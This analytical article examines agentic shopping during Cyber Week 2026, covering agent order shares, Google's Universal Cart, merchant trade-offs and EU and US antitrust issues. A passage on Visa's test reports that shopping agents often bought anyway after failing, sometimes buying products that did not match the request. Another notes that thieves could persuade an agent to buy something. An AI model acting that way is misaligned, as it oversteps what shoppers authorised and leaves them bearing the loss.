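Order sizes help to choose between these estimates. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that checks orders for a large network of merchants, published a running count, *Agentic BFCM* (2026). In that count, the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for purchases people made directly. At those averages, Stripe's 0.05% of spending would be about one order in 4,400. Manic's ratio is reasonably close to that, and would be closer if Stripe's total grew over the year. Bain's percentages instead imply that agents'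 orders are half the size of ordinary ones. Bain's estimate is worldwide and may include many small orders from countries where agents are used differently, so it is a weak guide to an American Cyber Week.

Forter separates orders that an agent placed from visits that an assistant referred and from sales that AI influenced. Its breakdown by agent is the most detailed available:

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September to November | How the agent checks out |
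|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | ACP |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | UCP |

International Business Times wrote that "autonomous agents" made under 1% of transactions, but Muse, which placed more than half of the orders in the table, asks users to approve each purchase. For the user this is native checkout, even though Muse works through the shop's own pages. The Cyber Week figures therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about whether people will let an agent fill in an order, but very little about whether they will let it buy without asking.

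People used their agents to buy more than cheap, routine items. Travel orders averaged $509 and physical goods $249, although 72% of all agent orders were under $200. *美国黑五消费* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, concluded that agents have their best opportunity in expensive, complicated purchases such as computers and trips, where comparing the options takes hours.

### How much of it was Google's

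By early December, Google had published no usage figures for Universal Cart, such as the number of users, carts, or orders paid for inside it. The closest figure is Forter's 2%, which covers orders that reached merchants through Google's protocol. It would exclude orders that shoppers moved to the shop's site and paid for there, as well as any order at a shop that does not use Forter.

Forter approved $9.9 billion of orders between 26 and 30 November. If agents accounted for 0.05% of that spending, as they did on Stripe's network, they spent about $5 million on some 23,000 orders. Google would have had around 450 of those orders at a rate of 2%, or 4,500 at ten times that rate. Both numbers are rough and hypothetical, and Google's checkout may be busiest at shops Forter doesn't serve. Still, they are tiny for a company whose services people use for shopping more than a billion times a day.

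Google's share in Cyber Week was no higher than its share over the 90 days from 1 September, although Universal Cart opened halfway through that period. Rounding could hide a rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. Orders placed by agents were growing very fast overall, so Google's must have grown quickly too for it to keep its share.

Meta's lead shows that the trust surveys could predict little. Bain's respondents trusted Google and other technology companies more than twice as much as AI platforms, yet ChatGPT placed about nine times as many of these orders as Google did. So few people buy through agents that the average person's opinion hardly matters yet, and availability matters more. Muse can try to order from any shop that does not block it, while Google's native checkout works only at shops that have connected to UCP and that Google has selected.

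In the week of 7 September, 85% of the agent orders that Forter saw were placed through a protocol, either ACP or UCP. By the week of 23 November, that share had fallen to 20%, and agents placed the rest through shops' ordinary pages. Orders through protocols still grew roughly fourfold, because total agent orders had risen sixteenfold since the start of September. But much of the case for Google rested on the idea that agents would need a common standard to buy things, and most of them did not use one in the first busy season.

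### Disappointing or just early

Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, said "the agentic growth is definitely disappointing." Landymore also quotes Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, who said that AI agents can solve shopping "but it's not really a problem to be solved", because many people enjoy it. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales.

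虎嗅网 argues that AI saves shoppers much of the time it takes to choose a product, but would save almost none by handling the payment. This is a better argument for scepticism than the enjoyment of shopping. Choosing a laptop can take an evening of reading about processors and screens, while paying takes a couple of minutes on any large shopping site. On this view, people will keep using AI to choose but have no particular reason to let it check out, however good the agents become.

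The argument is weaker for shops where the buyer has no account, and for tasks such as watching for a price drop overnight. But it fits the data well. By the estimate above, visits from AI services could have produced about $310 million of sales on Cyber Monday, while Stripe's agents averaged about $5 million a day.

Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, told the New York Times that agentic shopping was "a three-month-old technology" and still a small part of the business, but that the people who use it seem to like it and keep coming back. His Black Friday data, described in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), partly support him. Compared with the Friday before, the number of people buying through an agent rose 49%, their purchases rose 71%, and their spending rose 95%. A third of the Black Friday buyers were using an agent to buy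 for the first time. The other two thirds were about as many people as all the agent users a week earlier, as would be expected if few users were dropping out.

Black Friday inflates any such comparison because people buy more of everything that day. Someone who used an agent once in October and again during the sales also counts as returning. A quiet week in January would be a better test of whether these users have formed a habit.

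Growth rates are limited evidence for either side. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week as in last year's peak season. If Manic's rate of one in 6,150 held across Forter's network, last year's rate would have been about one in a million. 虎嗅网 suggests focusing less on such multiples and more on whether the agents' share reaches 1%, then 5%, then 10%. Much of the autumn's rise also followed a single launch, that of Muse. In the week when Forter first detected it, agent orders were up 229% on the month before.

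Shopify's orders from AI searches are still growing fast, but the growth has slowed. They were up nearly thirteenfold in May, but for the third quarter Shopify's president, Finkelstein, put the rise at 3.3 times, according to Ehsan, with AI traffic up 2.6 times. Finkelstein reported the same 3.3 multiple for Black Friday sales through AI agents in Shopify's Shop app, and called it the first Black Friday on which agents played "a real role". Shopify's merchants sold $7.6 billion that day (The Agile Brand Guide), but the company gave no dollar figure for the agents' share.

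Muse is the best test so far of what happens when anyone can have an agent for free. *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that Muse had passed 10 million users in the US and Canada about six weeks after its launch, and that about a quarter of them shopped with it, in orders averaging about $200. If each of those 2.5 million people had placed one $200 order, the total would be $500 million in six weeks, or about $12 million a day. Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses, saw less than half of that from all agents combined at the height of the season. Muse's other payment methods, such as Shop Pay, could explain the gap, but more likely many of these shoppers used Muse to look for products and bought them elsewhere.

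Most American shoppers had no agent that could pay for them in November, so the 0.05% does not measure how many people refuse to use one. OpenAI's wallet was limited to Pro subscribers, and Gemini's payments were only days old. The Cyber Week results rule out the idea that shoppers were eager to hand over the checkout, but AI checkout could either be starting slowly or remain a niche.

The companies may not be able to wait indefinitely to find out whether shoppers will let AI complete purchases. Landymore notes that agents cost more to run than chatbots and that Meta is counting on transaction fees to pay for Muse. A hypothetical 3% fee on everything Stripe recorded that weekend would have come to $600,000. Google can wait longer because it earns money from advertising in the meantime.

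### Whether an agent can be left alone to buy

Shoppers who want to approve each purchase have good reason to. In the autumn, Visa had 22 AI agents from 12 developers try to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba reported. The agents misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether the television had to work well with games.

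Failures matter less when the agent notices them, but in 54% of the failed trips it decided to buy anyway, sometimes choosing a product that did not meet the request (凤凰网). That amounts to nearly a quarter of all trips. Shoppers who delegate the purchase lose the chance to stop such a mistake at an approval screen and find out only when the product arrives.

Visa's test did not include real payments, and it used products that take some judgement to choose. An agent told to reorder the same printer ink would presumably do better. But real shops add other difficulties. 凤凰网 describes Muse trying and failing to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone. Its user lost no money, but after 17 hours Muse advised her to order them on Amazon herself.

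### Who bears the loss

If an agent buys a faulty charger, the shop, as merchant of record, still has to deal with it. Responsibility is less clear if the charger works but has the wrong plug, because the shop sent what the agent ordered and the card company paid what the agent approved. Best Buy now disclaims responsibility for mistakes by digital agents in its terms, according to 凤凰网. The shopper could still return the charger if the shop accepts returns, but she would not have that option with a non-refundable flight.

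American Express has gone furthest towards taking on this risk. It plans to protect cardholders against mistaken charges on eligible purchases made through registered agents. This would cover errors that ordinary card protection was never designed for, where nobody cheated and the goods are fine. The plan also gives developers a reason to register their agents and shoppers a reason to prefer registered ones.

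Shoppers may also have to bear the losses if their agent is hacked. American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, but a bank may argue that a customer who gave an agent access to her account authorised whatever it did. Banks have been moving toward that position. JPMorgan forbids outside agents to act for its customers, and a TechCrunch report of 18 November, to which Landymore links, described more banks telling customers who use AI agents that they are on their own even if they get hacked. Google's and OpenAI's payment tokens reduce the danger by keeping the card number from a thief who breaks into the agent, but they don't help if the thief persuades the agent to buy something.

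AP2's signed record would help a shopper if a hijacked agent exceeded the limits she had set. But if an agent paid a dishonest shop $30 for something worthless, the purchase might still be within those limits, and the record would then count against her.

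## Whether merchants and regulators accept Google as the middleman

Even if shoppers are willing, Google can take payment only at shops that agree to it. A shop that agrees may gain orders, but Google then handles the part of the sale where the customer decides and pays. Regulators also have a say, because Google has put its cart inside the search engine that brings many shops their customers.

### One sweater and two buttons

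Rijo describes Google's mock-up of the cart, which places a "Buy now" button for a fictional retailer, Everloom, above a button for checking out on Everloom's own site.

When a shopper saves an Everloom sweater in Google's cart, Everloom probably doesn't know she is interested until she asks to transfer it to the shop. According to Google's *购物车 API 实现*, part of a Chinese-language guide for developers, Google stores saved items itself and sends them to the shop in one request when the shopper asks. Everloom therefore can't email her a discount the next day, as it might if she had left the sweater in the shop's own cart.

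If she presses "Buy now", she pays with Google Pay, and Everloom receives her details and her order as it would for a sale on its own site. Everloom also has to send Google updates on the order. According to Google's answers to merchants' questions, Google keeps its own copy of the order until she asks for it to be deleted. Everloom can contact her about the sweater but may not have her consent to send marketing, because Google's checkout doesn't yet ask for it. Google plans to add an opt-in.

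Everloom also learns less about how she chose. *Google just built a checkout layer on top of your store*, a newsletter from the software vendor Aimerce, gives the example of Klaviyo, a marketing service that Shopify merchants use. The order still reaches Klaviyo through Shopify's servers, but Klaviyo's records of products viewed and checkouts started come from code on the shop's pages, which this shopper never opened. Everloom would know that she bought a grey sweater but not that she had looked at three coats first. Google gives merchants its own statistics on purchases made through its AI services, but a shop has little data of its own to check them against.

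Everloom also cannot easily show her a matching scarf before she pays, because Google controls the page. Everloom's first good opportunity is the order confirmation, which it sends itself.

If she presses the other button, Everloom's server replies with a link to a cart that already contains the sweater, and she continues on the shop's site. There the shop can suggest the scarf, invite her to join its loyalty programme and record what she looks at. Google's *Cart API* covers only this one-way transfer, not the payment, so Google does not learn from it whether she bought anything. Google may still learn this if Everloom reports its sales through Google's advertising tools.

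The shop handles returns on both routes, and its own terms apply to the purchase. In Google's checkout, the shopper must accept those terms before paying. The Keyword's *Google publishes help page for Universal Commerce Protocol* notes that merchants must first define their return policies in Merchant Center, the Google service where they manage their listings.

Everloom therefore has to weigh the orders it might gain through Google Pay against what it could sell on its own site. Suppose it makes $20 on each sweater. Of every 100 shoppers who reach checkout, 50 would complete the order if Google Pay were the only option, but only 40 would if they had to use the shop's site, where they may have to type in a card number. Everloom would make $1,000 through Google Pay and $800 through its own site. To make up the difference, it would have to earn another $5 per order on its site, from scarves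 now or from later purchases. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off may explain why a retailer with a wide range would prefer the transfer while a shop with a single product would prefer Google Pay.

The transfer is also easier to set up. According to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*, a shop that offers only the transfer can skip the full product-feed setup and the customer support details. A shop that offers native checkout has to build connections for starting, changing and completing an order, and agree to an addendum to Google's terms. Rijo pointed out that Google did not disclose in its launch post what merchants pay or agree to.

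### What a retailer loses by staying out

Suresh Ganapathy, who runs Google's consumer shopping products, said in Modern Retail's *Google’s Universal Cart will soon be available to Walmart, Target shoppers* (2026) that shoppers can add a retailer's products to the cart without any work by the retailer. He said the retailer needs UCP only if it wants a smoother checkout.

If Everloom stayed out, it would lose the "Buy now" button and the pre-filled cart, so shoppers would have to add the sweater again on its site. It would also miss sales made directly inside Google's ads. Google says that, unlike OpenAI with Instant Checkout, it does not consider native checkout when ranking a shop's offers. Even so, if two shops listed side by side sell the same charger for $27, the one with the button will probably sell more. A brand whose sweater nobody else sells would lose fewer sales this way.

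Joining has drawbacks that depend on which features a shop chooses. According to Rijo, PPC Land reported in its coverage of the protocol's January release that identity linking, which carries over shoppers' loyalty benefits, also gives AI agents access to order history. If Google uses that access, the retailer could be helping it gain some of the knowledge of past purchases that gives stores like Amazon an advantage over general assistants.

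### Who keeps the customer

Google tells merchants that they retain "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data because they are the merchant of record. This is largely true for the order itself, but being the legal seller does not determine where the customer shops next. Someone who bought a sweater from Everloom through Google may go to Everloom's site for another, or may ask Gemini, since Google already has her card and a record of her last order.

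Practical Ecommerce's *Google's AI Cart Will Remake Ecommerce* says that with Google's cart, merchants own the transaction but not the discovery of products or the intent to buy. Many people use carts as wishlists, saving items until payday or while they compare alternatives, and then return to the store to buy. If they save those items with Google, they return to Google instead. In the article's hypothetical example, a shopper saves a Japanese kitchen knife and that evening receives a suggestion for another set with better reviews and faster delivery. Google did not list such suggestions among the cart's features at launch, but the example shows what a retailer gives up when another company runs the cart. The article adds that Google's reminders might also help merchants by turning more saved items into sales.

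A retailer that stayed out of the cart might still lose shoppers from its own site. In Retail TouchPoints' *Google Universal Cart*, the analyst Bellamy Grindl called the cart less interesting than a wider trend in which people spend less time on brands' websites and get more of their recommendations from AI, search engines, social platforms and marketplaces.

Matt Maher, whose firm M7 Innovations develops shopping technology for brands, doubted that customers would regularly check Google's cart for deals or return much later to buy. Maher told Modern Retail that only Amazon, and perhaps Walmart and Target, see this behaviour. If Maher is right, retailers have less reason to fear the cart, but Google also gains much less from it.

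### How reluctant retailers are

Modern Retail's article quotes nobody from Walmart or Target. The executives who raised doubts on retailers' behalf work for firms that sell them software. The headline continued "getting their buy-in may be the hard part", where "their" more naturally refers to the two retailers' shoppers than to the retailers themselves.

Anthony Ferry, chief executive of the analytics company Wayvia, expected the cart to reduce traffic to retailers' sites, and thought the risk would grow if people began telling an assistant to buy milk. He predicted that retailers would invest in loyalty programmes to give people a reason to buy from them directly. Matt Howland, president of Cordial, thought the cart would limit how far retailers could tailor what they show each customer. Cordial automates retailers' emails and text messages, so its business depends on shops having direct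 contact with their customers. Howland may be right, but his company's interest is a reason not to treat his view as the retailers' own.

Howland also made a prediction: "You can get launch partners in AI incredibly easy", but "getting the follow-on partners is always hard." In May Google named six large retailers for the cart's checkout features, and in October it named the same six and no other large American retailer. This supports Howland only weakly, because both lists were examples and other retailers may have joined without being mentioned. Several large Canadian retailers also began selling through Google's AI services in November. The lists are better evidence that the first partners had not changed their minds, since Walmart and Target were still taking part after months of selling through Google.

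Google has not published a count of the merchants that take payment in the cart. We can't use the six named retailers as a minimum, because retailers can offer payment in the cart, the transfer, or both, and Ganapathy said only that some had chosen both. We also can't count every Shopify store with a UCP profile, because Google selects which merchants to admit, and Rijo found no figure for how many it had admitted by October.

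### The gatekeeper warning and Google's answer

In PaymentsJournal's *Google Universal Cart Positions AI as a One-Stop Storefront*, Don Apgar of the research firm Javelin advised retailers to look at what happened with search. Google helped young online shops get noticed at first, but niche retailers later fell below merchants that could spend heavily on search engine optimisation (making a site rank higher in results). Apgar worries that a service that is free and helpful while shops are joining may become expensive once they depend on it.

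Apgar mentions affiliate fees, which merchants commonly pay to the website that sent them a buyer, as a guide to what such dependence might cost. These fees are usually 10% of the sale, which on the $80 sweater would be $8, or 40% of Everloom's $20 profit. Google does not charge such a fee on the cart, and Ganapathy said it had no plans to take a cut. But Ganapathy also said the company was concentrating "right now" on giving shoppers and retailers a good experience, so it could still introduce a fee in later years.

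Google responds to the charge that it is a gatekeeper by calling itself "a matchmaker, not a marketplace". The retailer remains the seller, any retailer can use the protocol for free, and each decides which features to support. A retailer that dislikes native checkout can send every customer to its own site.

That is a real choice, and a much better one than ChatGPT's first checkout offered, but it covers how the sale ends, not whether Google holds the basket beforehand. Competition also makes it harder for a shop to refuse. If one shop adds a button and takes orders from a competitor, the competitor has a reason to add one too, even if both would rather customers visited their sites.

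The warning is about the future because, judging by Cyber Week, Google's checkout is still far too small to give it power over retailers. Google's power comes from search, where it already influences which shops customers see. If shoppers adopt the cart, that influence would make it hard for a retailer to leave.

### The European fine

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on the largest online platform companies, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Commission designated Google as one for its search engine in September 2023. One of these duties is not to rank its own services above similar ones from other companies.

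On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. According to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results, including shopping, hotels, transport and sports. The other €430 million was for restricting how developers in Google's app store could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

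The dispute over shopping results is much older than the DMA. *Remedies for Self Preferencing* (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026) recounts that the Commission fined Google $2.7 billion in 2017 and gave it 90 days to treat rival shopping services equally. The EU's Court of Justice upheld that fine in September 2024.

The new fine for search was small for a company of Google's size, at about 0.13% of Alphabet's yearly revenue according to *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, PPC Land's review of the 153-page decision. Failing to comply with the order to change could cost far more. Google had 60 days to comply, which PPC Land counts as ending on 21 September. For each day after that, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily revenue, or about €49 million, so ten days at the maximum would exceed the fine. The Commission would have to take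 another decision to impose these penalties. It also credited Google with "substantial progress" for testing new ways to present its free shopping, hotel and flight results.

### Why a cart in Search raises a similar question

The decision covers nine Google services, not including Universal Cart, AI Mode or AI Overviews. But the Commission also set out a general test for finding a breach, and a cart fits some of it well. The Commission asks whether Google offers a separate service within or alongside its search results, whether other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and whether Google treats its own more favourably.

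The Commission considers a shopping feature separate from a search engine when people can use it to filter and compare competing offers on the results page in order to make a transaction. A cart that tracks prices at several shops and then takes the payment goes further. The Commission also considers a feature separate if Google fills it from a chosen group of suppliers instead of searching all websites. Google chooses which merchants can use its checkout, so this part of the test would be hard for it to pass.

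It is less clear whether any rival service is similar enough to Google's. The Commission requires only that a rival perform similar tasks, not that it be a substitute, and price-comparison sites help people compare offers from many shops. But few independent services let people keep goods from unrelated retailers in one cart and pay there, so Google could argue that there is no similar service for it to treat unfairly.

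If such rivals exist, the remaining issue is prominence. Google could put "add to cart" buttons on product listings across its results page, while a rival's cart would be one click away at best. UCP is open, so a rival can use it to handle shop orders, but that doesn't give the rival a place in Google's results. The Commission has also rejected arrangements that, without good reason, require rivals to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence. In its view, that makes them suppliers to Google's service.

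Retailers' support would do little to help Google in such a case. The Commission does not have to show that anyone was harmed, and the rule protects competing services rather than the shops whose goods Google displays. A comparison site could have a valid complaint about the cart even if Walmart were happy with it.

Google has a serious counterargument, which it made about the nine services. It says that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that a search engine's role includes helping buyers and sellers find each other. The Commission rejected this argument, but Google was considering an appeal. PPC Land also mentions a case about AI Overviews in which a Frankfurt court took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product.

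If the Commission were to apply its reasoning to the cart, Google's main options would be to give similar services the same prominence or to remove the cart's special place in Search. A cart offered only in the Gemini app would fall outside the July decision, which is about Google Search, but it would lose much of the reach that made Google look strong.

Google and the Commission are still discussing how the decision's principles apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. In Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*, the Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group, warns that Google will be able to restrict competition again if the ban on favouring its own services doesn't cover these features. Shoppers in the United States can already save items to Universal Cart from AI Mode, so the talks could decide how Google would have to present a European version.

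### Why the plan leaves out the EU

Universal Cart is available only in the United States. On 20 May, Google published a plan to expand UCP checkout, which it can offer without the cart, to Canada and Australia in the coming months and to the UK later. The plan did not mention the EU.

In *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, Constantin (2026) of The Next Web writes that Europe's absence from the launch "is not an oversight" and connects it to the July fine. The article's summary goes further and describes the fine as a punishment for "exactly that kind of placement", meaning rival retailers' listings inside Google's own results. That description is too strong, because the Commission objected to Google favouring its own services over competing ones and has made no finding about the cart.

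Google also published its plan two months before the fine, so the fine itself cannot have influenced it. The DMA may still have done so, because Google could have expected enforcement. The Commission had opened its investigation in March 2024 and told Google a year later that the company appeared to be breaking the law.

The EU's Digital Markets Act probably makes a European launch riskier for Google, but the rollout plan is weak evidence that the law has kept Universal Cart out of the EU, because other explanations are at least as simple. The plan also leaves out Japan and India, which European law can't explain. The three countries it names, Canada, Australia and the UK, are mostly English-speaking, which makes them easy places for an American company to expand into first. Payment rules may matter too. The EU and the UK generally require an extra identity check for online card payments,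 and Google's AI checkout does not yet use the kind of Google Pay transaction that has one built in. This would also help to explain why the UK comes after Canada and Australia.

### American antitrust limits

American courts have also restricted Google. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors.

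Mehta's order affects how shoppers reach the cart more than how the cart works. Google could still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but not to keep other assistants off the phone, so a rival with its own checkout could compete to be installed alongside it. The order dealt mainly with distribution and data, whereas the European decision deals with how Google displays its own services once a shopper is searching.
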